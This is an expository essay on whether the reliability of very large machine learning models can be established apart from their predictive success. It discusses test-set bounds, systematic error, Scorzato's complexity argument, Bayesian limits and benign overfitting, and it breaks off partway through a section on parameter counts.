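# Whether the reliability of models with very many parameters can be established, and how this differs from predictive success

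## Predicting well and being reliable

A machine learning model is reliable if its errors stay within a stated rate and severity under stated conditions of use. Predictive success is a narrower property, a high share of correct predictions on data not used to fit the model. Modern neural networks, some with more than a trillion adjustable parameters, are very successful at prediction. Philosophers, statisticians and engineers disagree about whether anyone can establish their reliability. Doing so would require evidence, before a model goes into use, that justifies a statement about how often and how badly it will fail.

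### Parameters, training sets and test sets

A model in this sense is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output. A spam filter, for example, takes the text of an email and returns "spam" or "not spam". The function contains numbers called parameters. A very simple filter might have one parameter per word, so that "lottery" counts toward "spam" and "agenda" counts against it. A computer, rather than a person, sets these values. It starts from arbitrary ones and adjusts them step by step until the outputs agree as well as possible with the training set, a collection of examples whose right answers are already known. This process is called fitting, or training, and a fitted model is the function with its parameters fixed at their final values.

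A neural network is the same kind of model on a larger scale, with many layers of simple arithmetic, each working on the results of the one before. Unlike the weight on "lottery", a single parameter in a large network usually has no obvious meaning. According to teaching material from the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* program, roughly half the parameters in a transformer, the design behind current language models, are in the feed-forward layers, and what those layers compute is still a fairly open question.

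Networks grew because larger ones predicted better. Researchers found "scaling laws", which describe how a network's error on its training task falls predictably as its parameters, data and computing power increase together. *Trillions of Parameters*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists 110 million parameters for Google's language model BERT in 2018, 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3, and 1.6 trillion for Google's Switch Transformer at the start of 2021. In November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro for download. *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time.

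A model with that many parameters can overfit, meaning that it fits the training set closely but predicts later cases badly. Grote, Genin and Sullivan illustrate this in *Reliability in Machine Learning* by fitting a straight line and a polynomial of degree five to scattered points. If one point moves, the best straight line hardly changes, but the polynomial may change a lot because it is flexible enough to follow each point. In the extreme case, a deep network trained on pure noise fits its training set very well and fails on everything afterwards. For a model this flexible, a close fit to the training set is almost no evidence that it will predict later cases well.

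The usual remedy is for the builders to keep some of the data, called the test set, out of the fitting and use it afterwards to estimate the model's accuracy.

### What a test score guarantees

Suppose the filter labels 9,700 of 10,000 test emails correctly, for a measured accuracy of 97%. Its true accuracy is the probability that it correctly labels an email drawn at random from the same source as the test emails. Nobody can observe that probability directly, so the question is how far the measured accuracy might be from it.

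Once the parameters are frozen, each test email works like the toss of a biased coin, which comes up "right" with some fixed but unknown probability. The test set is 10,000 tosses of that coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often the average of independent, bounded quantities can stray far from its expected value. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024), in lecture notes for a course at Georgia Tech, write it out for a single fixed classifier:

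$$P\left(|\hat{R} - R| \geq \epsilon\right) \leq 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the error rate on the test set, $R$ the true error rate, $n$ the number of test cases and $\epsilon$ the margin. (Accuracy is one minus the error rate, so the margin is the same for both.) For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin:

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{3.689}{20{,}000}} \approx 0.0136$$

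So this filter's true accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured figure, between 95.6% and 98.4%. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases, and reducing it to 0.1 percentage points requires about 1.8 million.

The formula does not include the number of parameters. A filter with fifty parameters and a network with 2.8 trillion get the same margin from the same 10,000 cases, because the inequality concerns only the coin's bias, not what produces it. This counts against the view that size alone makes a model impossible to assess.

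The guarantee has conditions. The proof in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), a doctoral thesis, requires that the test cases be drawn independently from one distribution and be independent of the training set. For the guarantee to extend to use, later cases must also be drawn independently from that distribution. The builders also may not use the test set to choose the model. If they try forty filters on it and keep the best, that filter's score is partly luck, and the formula for one fixed classifier no longer applies. Strictly, as Grote and colleagues point out, a test set is good for one use. They also note that the guarantee holds only before the test set is drawn. It describes how rarely sampling produces a misleading test set, and an unlucky team can still end up with one.

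In practice, researchers are less strict with test sets. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that statistical theory prescribed locking test sets away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet, where model builders have competed on them ever since. Language models add a further difficulty because they train on web text, and nobody can say with confidence which test questions it included.

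Even with every condition met, the guarantee leaves out most of what someone relying on the model would want to know.

The filter's 97% figure applies only to emails like those in the test set, and spammers change their wording. A difference between the cases a model was fitted and tested on and the cases it is used on is called distribution shift. It can also happen without an opponent. When the virus behind COVID-19 mutated, many of the early symptoms lost their predictive value, and any model that relied on them got worse.

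It also covers only an average. Suppose 95% of mail is in English and 5% is in Portuguese. A filter that is right 99.5% of the time on the English mail and half the time on the Portuguese mail scores about 97% overall, but Portuguese speakers would not call it reliable. They need some sign of which outputs to doubt. Many models attach a confidence to each output, which helps if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the outputs with 80% confidence should be correct. The usual measure of calibration sorts outputs into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of outputs. Calibration is not sufficient, though. A filter that attached 97% confidence to every email would be perfectly calibrated if it were right 97% of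 the time overall, but it would not help Portuguese speakers because its confidence would be the same for their mail as for the rest.

The formula counts every error the same, so losing a newsletter adds as much to the tally as losing a letter about a hospital appointment. Durán (2025) reports in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that the philosopher Paul Humphreys has made a similar objection to any definition of reliability that only counts errors. Humphreys argues that an egregious misrepresentation should lower our trust in an algorithm, however rarely it happens.

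Tests are worst at detecting rare failures. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 cases has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 10,000. The US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Hours and emails are different units, but a margin of 1.4 percentage points is clearly too wide to support claims about failures that rare.

### Statistical and systematic error

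Hoeffding's inequality bounds only one kind of error, which comes from chance in sampling. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, borrows a broader distinction from the physical sciences, between statistical and systematic errors. Statistical errors come from sources whose distribution is known. Systematic errors come from everything else, such as a distorted measuring device, a biased selection of data, a wrong model or badly fitted parameters. Even random noise counts as systematic error when its statistical properties are unknown.

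More data reduces statistical error but can leave systematic error unchanged. For example, reviewers of a widely used test of AI customer-service agents found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including some in the answer key. An agent that correctly solves a task with a wrong answer key is marked wrong, and repeating the test would make the score more precise without correcting this error.

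The philosopher of technology Juan Durán (2025) describes a harder case in *Beyond transparency*. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to distinguish people whom courts had convicted or police wanted from people without criminal convictions, using only their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of them of people without convictions. The network's area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, was 0.954. To check for overfitting, Wu and Zhang shuffled the labels at random and trained the network again. Its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance.

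That control shows that the network had picked up a real difference between the two groups of photographs, but not that the difference has anything to do with crime. A test set drawn from the same two groups would contain the same difference. Wu and Zhang did take account of lighting, camera angle and clothing, but such checks can catch only distortions that someone has thought of. Durán concludes that Wu and Zhang had no justification for believing anyone was a criminal on the basis of a face, however well the network scored.

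Estimating a systematic error therefore requires additional assumptions, for example about how next year's email will differ from this year's or how the photographs reached the database. Those assumptions need support too. Scorzato asks which assumptions we may use to assess our assumptions, and stresses that physics and medicine face the same problem.

### Four meanings of reliability

People who disagree about whether large models can be reliable often mean different things by the word. For Scorzato, assessing reliability means estimating the uncertainty of a model's predictions, including systematic uncertainty, in a precise probabilistic sense. Durán calls an algorithm reliable when it has a propensity to give true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand. Engineers have an official definition in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International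 Electrotechnical Commission. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four parts after surveying practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control.

| Source | Reliability is | What a test score contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Scorzato | an uncertainty that one can estimate | the statistical part of the estimate |
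| Durán | a propensity to give true outputs | one indicator among several |
| Engineering (Electropedia) | the probability of performing as required over an interval, under given conditions | a failure rate per case, if test conditions match those of use |
| Rabanser and colleagues | consistency, robustness, predictability and safety | very little, if it is an average over single runs |

Durán defines reliability as a propensity, which includes how a model would perform on hard cases it has not yet been given. A model could therefore have a perfect record and still be unreliable, because no hard cases came up. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) has since limited this propensity to the kinds of cases in which people use the system for a given task, so a tool for reading chest scans can be reliable even if it reads knee scans badly.

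The engineering definition concerns getting through a whole interval without failure, and Electropedia allows that interval to be a stretch of time, a distance or a number of operating cycles. Our filter is 97% accurate, but if its errors are independent, its chance of handling 100 emails in a row without a mistake is $0.97^{100}$, or about 5%. The "given conditions" in the definition matter just as much. They include the mode of operation, the environment and the maintenance, and a reliability figure is incomplete without them.

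Rabanser and colleagues define consistency as behaving the same way when given the same task again, and robustness as continuing to perform well when conditions change. Predictability means that a model's confidence tracks its success, and it includes calibration. They deliberately define safety narrowly, as keeping the harm from failures small. A model could do well on one of these and badly on another.

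*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure affects scores. It tested 18 language models on questions that people find easy, grouped in families of four. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants. Much of that drop may come from independent errors adding up, since a model that errs independently 3% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 88.5% of the time. The lower figure is still the relevant one for someone who needs four right answers in a row.

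### The question and the five answers

Only some uses of a model raise the problem. When a network proposes candidate drugs and a laboratory tests each one, researchers can rely on the tests rather than the network. The problem arises when such checks are impractical, as in a control system that must act within milliseconds, or when the concern is what the model has missed.

For those uses, Scorzato distinguishes the reliability of deep networks from their predictive success. Statisticians long regarded fitting too many parameters as hopeless. Deep networks often have far more parameters than training examples and still predict impressively, so nobody can dismiss them by counting parameters. But their success does not establish whether anyone can also ensure their reliability.

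There are five main answers. Scorzato argues that a model resting on too many assumptions is hard to assess, however well it predicts. Learning theorists reply that data can guarantee accuracy whatever the number of parameters, and the inequality above is their simplest example. Durán holds that sound methods and scientific practice can justify trust in a model without inspection of its internal workings. Engineers who certify computers for aircraft and power stations accept testing as evidence, but only for modest claims. Some researchers who study the internal workings of networks think the evidence has to come from those workings. The answers differ on whether success on test data carries over to use, whether more accurate models are also more reliable, and whether external checks can substitute for a reliable model.

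## The view that models with too many assumptions resist assessment

Infinitely many models fit any finite set of observations, and those models disagree about cases nobody has observed. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination. Neural networks are a good example because, with enough parameters, they can approximate almost any function. Suppose we add an invented example to the spam filter's training set, a message your bank will send next week, and label it "spam". Some setting of the parameters fits this example and all the old emails, while another fits the old emails equally well but labels the bank's message "not spam". The old emails are consistent with both settings, so how a trained filter labels the message also depends on the network's design, its starting values and the details of its training.

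Scorzato infers that no error estimate can be free of assumptions, because an estimate of future errors is a claim about unobserved cases. Accepting only tested assumptions would not help, since Newton's laws passed every test for over two centuries before physicists found conditions in which they fail. He also rejects some enthusiasts' hope that flexible networks would bring a "theory-free" science. *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) criticizes the same hope, which it calls "model-free" knowledge, arguing that it confuses predictive performance with reasoning about what one knows.

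*Finally, a paper on the philosophy of error analysis in ML*, a review from HLRS, the high-performance computing center in Stuttgart, points out that nothing so far separates networks from physics. Any difference must lie in how many assumptions each makes and whether anyone can review them.

### Choosing the rivals

For Scorzato, assessing a model's reliability takes two steps. The first is to choose a class of rival models that might legitimately describe the same phenomena. The second is to compute a confidence range from the spread of the class's predictions, giving more weight to rivals that fit the data better. Statisticians have many tools for the second step, but not for choosing the rivals, and a class with the wrong members gives a precise range that does not measure the model's reliability.

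*On the role of simplicity in science* (Scorzato, 2014) gives the example of gravity. Many modified theories fit the observations as precisely as Einstein's general relativity, yet physicists usually agree without much discussion that most of them are clearly worse. The only known way to state many of these theories is to start with Einstein's (or Newton's) and add terms, which make the theory longer but no more accurate.

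In *A simple model of scientific progress*, Scorzato (2016) turns this habit into a definition. Model A is better than model B on a topic if A is simpler and at least as accurate, or more accurate and no more complex. The state of the art is the set of models that no other model beats in this sense, and Scorzato proposes this set as the class of rivals. It can include both a short, rough formula and a longer, more precise one.

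Accuracy alone could not define reliability. If only agreement with data mattered, the best theory would be a list of all experimental reports. Requiring successful predictions of new results doesn't solve the problem either. Scorzato imagines a professor who gives each of many students a different arbitrary extension of an existing theory, so that together they cover every possible outcome of the next experiment. One student will predict the outcome correctly and have a perfect record. To discount that record, we need to know something about the student's theory besides its success.

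### What a network assumes

In this argument, a model's assumptions are everything needed to reproduce its outputs and compare them with data. For a typical textbook theory, Scorzato puts the total at very roughly 100 to 10,000 characters, including about ten background theories covering such things as mathematics, basic physics and the measuring instruments. The same assumptions apply to a very wide range of phenomena. Evidence from many fields also constrains the numbers a theory takes from these background theories, so nobody can adjust them freely to fit one experiment.

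Almost nothing in a network comes from background science, and its architecture and the kind of data it learned from are not enough to determine its predictions. Physicists have a similar problem with Monte Carlo calculations, which estimate quantities from long chains of random steps. They often cannot prove that the result is independent of the starting point, but they have rules of practice and diagnostic checks that work well, and they can list those rules as assumptions in place of the details. Nobody has found such rules for networks, so Scorzato counts the details themselves as assumptions, meaning either the full set of parameters or the starting values and the training data.

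*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) collects evidence that a network's starting values affect how well it learns. In one image classification task, a network learned successfully with starting values drawn from one distribution, but failed to learn when its designers changed a single number in that distribution. In another experiment, a similar change altered the error rate on test data by up to 12 percentage points. For comparison, the winning error rate in the main image recognition contest fell by 13.7 points between 2012 and 2017.

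This evidence only partly supports the argument. The strategy for drawing the starting values mattered most in these experiments, and it can be stated in one line. Knowing the strategy might be enough for someone who only wants the error rate, but the particular values matter more for reproducing individual predictions, since two filters can both be 97% accurate and misclassify different emails.

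Networks also come with no stated range of conditions in which they are reliable. A gas law holds within stated ranges of temperature and pressure, so a user can tell from a thermometer reading when not to rely on the law. Networks form their own features during training, and because those features are not fully understood, nobody can state similar limits for a network in measurable terms.

### How complexity hinders assessment

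Scorzato describes three ways in which complexity indirectly affects reliability. He does not argue that a complex model must be unreliable, or that we should reject networks for being complex. His rule applies only to models that are equally accurate on the same topic, and for most of what networks do there is no simpler rival.

One argument that models with too many assumptions resist assessment concerns interpretability, commonly defined as the degree to which a human can understand the cause of a decision. In this argument, the causes of a model's outputs are its assumptions, so interpretability amounts to simplicity. If nobody can review the assumptions, it is hard even to say precisely what model we are assessing.

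Another effect is that the class of rivals becomes hard to identify. A short theory has few competitors that are equally short and accurate, but a network with billions of parameters has an enormous number of variants that are no more complex than it is, and someone would have to check each for accuracy before including or excluding it. As the class grows, the confidence range widens and its width becomes uncertain. This is the most direct of the three effects because it bears on the error estimate itself.

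Having too many assumptions also makes progress harder. When a simple theory fails, few small changes could save it, so researchers can tell from the failure what to discard. A complex model can be adjusted again to accommodate the failure, and it is difficult to tell what the adjustment made worse. Textbook theories have a long record of unambiguous improvements, which Scorzato counts among the reasons people trust them. That record is a reason for confidence in a field, but it provides little information about the error rate of any particular model.

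### Counting assumptions in any language

This view requires a meaningful way to count assumptions, but the length of a theory's statement depends on the language used. We can define a single symbol to stand for any number of laws. As Scorzato notes, we could let Ξ stand for all the equations of particle physics and gravity, and fundamental physics would become Ξ = 0. If such definitions were legitimate, no theory would be simpler than any other.

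He answers that a theory has to connect with things we can measure. A measurement gives a value and a margin, such as 30.15 ± 0.05 °C. If a laboratory record gave the temperature as "either 29.31 or 32.05", each to within a hundredth of a degree, we would suspect a mistake and measure again. So a quantity counts as measurable only if a reading of it covers one connected interval.

Scorzato shows how a trick language can fail this test, using a ball on a mushroom-shaped billiard table. In ordinary coordinates, the law of motion takes about 35 characters, plus a few more for the shape of the table. The law shortens to "ξ = constant" if ξ labels each path by the ball's starting position and momentum. But motion on this table is chaotic, so balls that start almost together soon move in quite different directions. After a few bounces, the balls within a millimeter of a given point have come from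 many tiny, separate starting regions. An observation of the ball then corresponds to many disconnected regions of ξ values, so nobody can report it as one value with a margin of error. One could add instructions for converting ξ into a position at each later time, but they get longer with every bounce.

These considerations lead to the definition of epistemic complexity. Let $|\sigma_L(M)|$ be the length of all the assumptions of model $M$ in language $L$. In symbols, the definition in Scorzato amounts to

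$$C(M) = \min_{L}\,|\sigma_L(M)|$$

where the minimum covers only formulations that link the model to the data through measurable quantities. Because it is a minimum over languages, it does not depend on which one we happen to use. Nobody can compute it exactly, so in practice he estimates it from the shortest formulation known.

The billiard argument works for theories that include some physics, which networks generally do not. For networks, the corresponding argument uses adversarial examples instead of chaos. These are inputs that the network misjudges, often with high confidence, after a change too small for people to see. In a network that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, the last layer in effect reduces each photograph to a number $\xi_0$ between 0 and 1. If we describe photographs by that number, the network has a single parameter, $w = 1/2$, and answers "cat" when $\xi_0 < w$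 and "dog" otherwise.

The number $\xi_0$ indicates whether the network will predict a cat, not whether the photograph shows one. Scorzato calls images that the network predicts to be cats "p-cats". A person looking at a photograph can determine its colors only to a limited precision. With adversarial examples, two photographs can match within that precision although one has $\xi_0$ near 0 and the other has $\xi_0$ near 1. Looking at a photograph is therefore not enough to determine $\xi_0$, so the one-parameter description is not admissible. Scorzato does not claim to have proved that no short and measurable description exists. But nobody has found one, so the standard description, with all its parameters, remains the best estimate of the network's complexity.

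This is the weakest part of the case. HLRS objects that the definition of "measurable" is nearly circular, since it rules out almost exactly what adversarial examples are. The choice of instrument is also questionable. The limit on precision comes from human eyesight, but a computer that reads the image file has every exact pixel value and can calculate $\xi_0$. The billiard does not have this problem, because any instrument, however precise, fails after some number of bounces. A standard trained network, by contrast, is a fixed function whose $\xi_0$ changes continuously with the input, so a precise enough instrument will always work.

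The preferred explanation of adversarial examples in HLRS is concentration of measure, a property of spaces with very many dimensions. In such spaces, most points can lie close to any boundary that divides the space into two sizable parts. If this explanation is right, adversarial examples would arise however one specified the model, and they would not be a sign that networks in particular are complex.

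### Bayesian, ensemble and network-based estimates

Researchers have several methods for estimating the uncertainty in a network's outputs, but Scorzato argues that none avoids the problem of choosing rival models. The simplest method uses the network's own confidence scores, but these tend to become more overconfident as inputs get further from the training data, where a warning would be most useful.

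Many researchers regard Bayesian methods as the right approach in principle and object only to the amount of computation they require. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible parameter values, and updates it with data to get a posterior. The choice of prior is largely arbitrary. The usual defense is that the choice stops mattering with enough data. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem makes this precise for models with a fixed number of parameters.

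The defense works well for one parameter. Suppose our prior for the spam filter's accuracy is worth 20 imaginary emails, 10 of them labeled correctly. If the filter then labels 9,700 of 10,000 test emails correctly, the estimate is 9,710/10,020, or 96.9%, and the prior has almost no influence. Now suppose the 10,000 emails came from 10,000 different senders and we want a separate accuracy for each. Our estimate for a sender is 11/21, or 52%, if the filter labeled that sender's one email correctly, and 10/21, or 48%, if it didn't. We have as many data points as before, but the prior now almost entirely determines each estimate.

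*Bernstein von Mises Theorems for Gaussian Regression with increasing number of regressors* (2010) explains the difficulty in general terms. For the data to dominate, the prior must be almost flat across the region where the posterior concentrates. That region has to be large enough to contain the posterior and small enough for the prior to be flat on it, and the more parameters there are, the harder it is to satisfy both conditions. Katsevich (2023), in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, gives rates for a family of models that includes logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no predictions. With $d$ parameters and $n$ data points, up to negligible terms,

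$$\mathrm{TV} \leq \delta\sqrt{\frac{d^2}{n}}$$

TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the posterior and its prior-free limit give to the same event, and $\delta$ depends on the model. So it is enough for $n$ to be much larger than $d^2$, where earlier results required $d^3$. $d^2$ is 2,500 for a filter with 50 parameters and $10^{18}$ for a model with a billion.

These theorems give sufficient conditions, for models much simpler than deep networks. They do not prove that the prior dominates in a large network, only that we lack the usual assurance that it does not. *Far from Asymptopia* describes a small case, with 26 parameters and 26 observations, in which a standard prior that many statisticians use as a neutral default pulled the result about 20 standard deviations away from the best fit.

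Versions of the theorem exist for models with more parameters than data. According to Scorzato, they assume that most parameters are close to zero, and whether that is true depends on how one chooses to write the model. He also notes that the theorem describes a fixed model and a growing amount of data, whereas in machine learning labeled data are expensive and training produces new candidate models very quickly. Even a perfect Bayesian calculation only compares models within a class and cannot justify the class itself.

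Ensemble methods train several networks and treat disagreement among them as uncertainty. Scorzato groups these methods with frequentist ones, whose error estimates hold only if the model is valid for some parameter values near the fitted ones. Ten networks trained on the criminal-face classifier's photographs, for example, could all pick up the same accidental difference between the two groups, and their agreement would look like certainty.

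One could also train a second network to recognize when the first is likely to be wrong, but then both networks have to be trusted. Scorzato concedes that physicists also test the laws of physics with instruments that rely on those laws. He thinks their position is better because the laws are few and have to hold across many domains at once.

### Whether an error rate needs rivals

Many users may not need both steps of the two-step procedure. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the standard definition, in which a classifier's true error rate depends only on that classifier and the distribution of cases. Rival classifiers do not affect this rate or the margin that Hoeffding's inequality puts around a test score. If the conditions of use are fixed, it seems that we can skip the first step.

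Scorzato replies that a success rate on test data is the simplest frequentist estimate. It depends on the assumption that future cases will follow the same distribution, and nobody can define a model's scope in a way that is safe against all future surprises. That is true, but it is equally true of a filter with fifty parameters. The assumption concerns the supply of email rather than the filter's internal workings, so the reply does not show that complexity makes this kind of estimate worse. HLRS also expresses surprise that he does not discuss cross-validation, in which researchers split the data into parts, fit the model on all but one, test it on the part left out, and repeat until each part has been left out once. This is probably the most typical form of error analysis in machine learning, and it too fails when the cases are not independent draws from one source.

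Rivals matter more when the question is about a particular case. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, describes a 40-year-old American man who smokes heavily and wants to know whether he will be alive in 15 years. He belongs to the class of 40-year-old American men and to the class of heavy smokers, which have different survival rates. An email from a Portuguese hospital belongs to the class of all email, on which our filter is 97% accurate, and to the class of Portuguese email, on which it is right half the time. Choosing the relevant class means deciding which features matter, and a test score does not show which ones do.

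Buchholz argues that deep networks overcome this problem in some settings, because they can use very many features at once without overfitting. Scorzato accepts that they sometimes do and says that the task is to characterize when. This seems the right response. The argument about rivals is weak against an average error rate under fixed conditions but considerably stronger against claims about individual cases or changed conditions.

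### Whether the count is fair

A long list of parameters may have a much shorter description. The starting values usually come from a random number generator, which can reproduce them all from one short number, the seed. If the software and hardware are held fixed, the training code, seed and training data can determine the whole network. Scorzato's definition allows for this because it uses the shortest formulation, and he considers counting the training data instead of the parameters when that is shorter.

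Even with this saving, networks are far more complex than textbook theories. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, contains about 184 million color values, while the top of his range for a textbook theory is 10,000 characters. Networks are more complex on either count, even if HLRS is right that the "standard formulation" of a network is unclear.

His treatment of logistic regression is inconsistent in a more serious way. He does not count its fitted coefficients as assumptions, because the data determine them uniquely. Yet he says in a note that anyone who derives parameters from data must count the data as well. By that rule, he should count the data used in logistic regression too. The real difference is that a network's parameters, unlike the regression's coefficients, depend on the values the computer starts from. His argument therefore seems to rely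 more on insensitivity to details than on length.

Sterkenburg and colleagues question whether the simplicity of a single model is a stable property, since an encoding that gives one model a short description can give another a long one. They also know of no theorem that connects a single model's simplicity to its accuracy on new cases. The theorems they do know of concern classes of models, and a small class gives good guarantees even if every model in it is complicated. Counting parameters can also be very misleading. The curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have only one parameter, yet for any number of points there is some arrangement that these curves can separate into two groups in every possible way.

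Scorzato could reply in two ways. First, he could measure a model by the length of its whole description rather than by its number of parameters. That length would include the digits of $\alpha$, which must take at least $2^n$ different values to produce every possible grouping of $n$ points, so some of those values need about $n$ binary digits to write down. Second, he could say that he claimed only that people can assess simple models, not that such models predict better. He also notes that the usual measure of a class's flexibility is zero for a theory with no adjustable parameters, however many arbitrary exceptions its author has written into it.

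The dispute does not settle which class to use. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that simpler classes have better guarantees, but that these guarantees are relative to the class, and we need prior knowledge to judge whether the class is any good. His argument shares this last point with learning theory.

### Whether it proves too much

Scorzato argues that people need to understand a model's assumptions, but not every step from input to output. This is a reply to the objection that, if complexity prevented assessment, scientists could not assess the simulations that much of modern science relies on, which perform millions of operations no person could follow. A few equations determine all those operations, and scientists know that details such as the random seed do not affect the conclusions. People need to understand the full mechanism only when nobody knows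 which details matter.

Simple assumptions do not guarantee predictable results. Stein and Raidl use the logistic map, a one-line model of population growth:

$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1 - x_n)$$

The logistic map, which repeatedly replaces x with 4x(1 − x), gives 0.530 after ten steps if x starts at 0.51, but 0.996 if x starts at 0.52. Because the rule is so short, anyone can work out how quickly an error in the starting value grows, and so when to stop trusting the forecast. This supports the view that simple assumptions make a model easier to assess even when it predicts poorly.

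Simulations differ less from networks than the reply suggests. Stein and Raidl note that simulations suffer from rounding errors and that their results can depend on how a programmer implemented them. Researchers who train networks have complete access to the code, the data and the update rule, which is more than scientists ever have for a natural system. They still find it hard to anticipate, even roughly, what a given choice of starting values will do. A model can therefore remain opaque even to people with full access to it. The objection to networks would also apply, probably rightly, to a simulation whose results change with small details of the code.

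Other recent papers question whether complexity is the main difficulty. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that large collections of molecules are also complex, and attributes the problem to the features that networks learn, which people cannot readily interpret. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports the philosopher Emily Sullivan's view that what limits scientific understanding is "link uncertainty", roughly a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. On this view, a complex model with good supporting evidence could provide more understanding than a simple model without it. The criminal-face case fits this view, because evidence connecting the photographs to crime was missing and a smaller network would not have supplied it.

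*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) distinguishes whether a model's predictions match outcomes from whether the model works the way the phenomenon does. Even perfect predictions would not settle the second question. Someone who needs only accurate predictions can therefore accept a weaker test than the comparison of theories that Scorzato takes from physics. But that comparison matters if they want a reason to expect the predictions to stay accurate in new settings.

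### Ways forward

The most obvious remedy would be to find simple rules that make a network's outputs stable, as physicists have done for Monte Carlo methods. Those rules could replace billions of parameters on the list of assumptions. Scorzato is not confident that such rules exist, because a network's flexibility may be inseparable from its sensitivity to details. Stein and Raidl reach a similar conclusion about training, which depends on the starting values, on feedback between each parameter and all the others, and on the particular training data. They argue that removing these dependencies would fundamentally change how networks learn.

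He also suggests using networks to discover features for simpler models. This helps only if people can measure the features directly. If the simpler model still needs the network to compute its inputs, assessing it requires assessing all of the network's assumptions.

Researchers can also study limiting cases that mathematicians can solve exactly, such as networks with infinitely wide layers. They could then check real networks against those solutions, or describe a real network as a small departure from one of them, which might take far fewer assumptions.

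The most concrete proposal is to restrict networks to tasks where training can cover every possible input, such as reading printed characters in a limited set of fonts. Designers would have to include every relevant shift, rotation, background and kind of noise in the training data, and ideally reduce the number of parameters to the number of ways the inputs actually vary. Scorzato warns that even then it is difficult to check that nothing is missing, and that adversarial examples may remain unless irrelevant changes to the input have exactly no effect on the network's output.

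## The view that data can guarantee accuracy whatever the number of parameters

A held-out test set bounds a finished model's error rate whatever its size. Learning theorists have also used the training data alone to derive guarantees that limit how far a model's error on new cases can exceed its error on the training data. In the most successful of these guarantees, the limit depends on how small a file the model can be compressed into rather than on how many parameters it has.

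### Overfitting in large networks

The classical way to prevent overfitting was to restrict the class of functions from which training could choose. Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, explain that the aim was to keep this quantity small:

$$\sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \left|L(f) - \hat{L}(f)\right|$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class, $L(f)$ is the true error of a function $f$, and $\hat{L}(f)$ is its error on the training set. The expression is the largest gap between the two errors for any function in the class. If this gap is small, whichever function training produces will have a training error close to its true error.

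For large networks, the largest gap is very large. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) discusses a 2016 experiment in which Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained networks on photographs with random labels. The networks fitted these labels even though the labels had no relation to the photographs. The same kind of network predicted well after training on the correct labels. The class of networks is the same in both cases, so a theory that considers only the class cannot distinguish them.

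Large networks often fit noisy data almost perfectly and still predict well, which statisticians call benign overfitting. This contradicts another lesson of most classical textbooks, that a model that fits noisy data too closely will predict badly. Bartlett and colleagues can analyze benign overfitting in simpler models, where the fitted function is the sum of a simple part that is useful for prediction and a "spiky" part that absorbs the noise. Suppose people mislabeled 50 of the spam filter's training emails. The filter could fit all 50 mistakes by following a sensible rule everywhere except in a tiny region around each of those emails. New emails would almost never fall in those regions, so fitting the mistakes would do little harm.

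For one standard type of linear regression, mathematicians know when this happens. The data must vary strongly in a few directions, which are enough for prediction, and weakly in a great many others, over which the noise can spread thinly. Bartlett and colleagues conjecture that something similar is true of deep networks, but have proved it only for simplified ones.

In double descent, a related and surprising effect, a model's error on new cases first falls as it gains parameters, then rises as the model overfits, and then falls again. The error peaks around the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example. At that point, essentially only one setting of the parameters fits, and the noise in the examples distorts it. With more parameters, many settings fit equally well, and training tends to find one of the simpler ones. Wilson traces the effect to 1989 work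 on much simpler models and reproduces it with a linear model.

He also cites experiments in which researchers drew parameter values at random until some fit the training data. The resulting networks predicted about as well as normally trained ones. This is relevant to underdetermination because most of the settings that fit the same emails may have similar error rates, even if they disagree about the next email.

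### Why parameter count misleads

Wilson argues that the number of parameters is a poor measure of a model's complexity, and that none of these effects is peculiar to neural networks. His main example is a polynomial with many terms, $w_0 + w_1x + w_2x^2 + \dots$, fitted by minimizing

$$\text{error on the data} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1.$$

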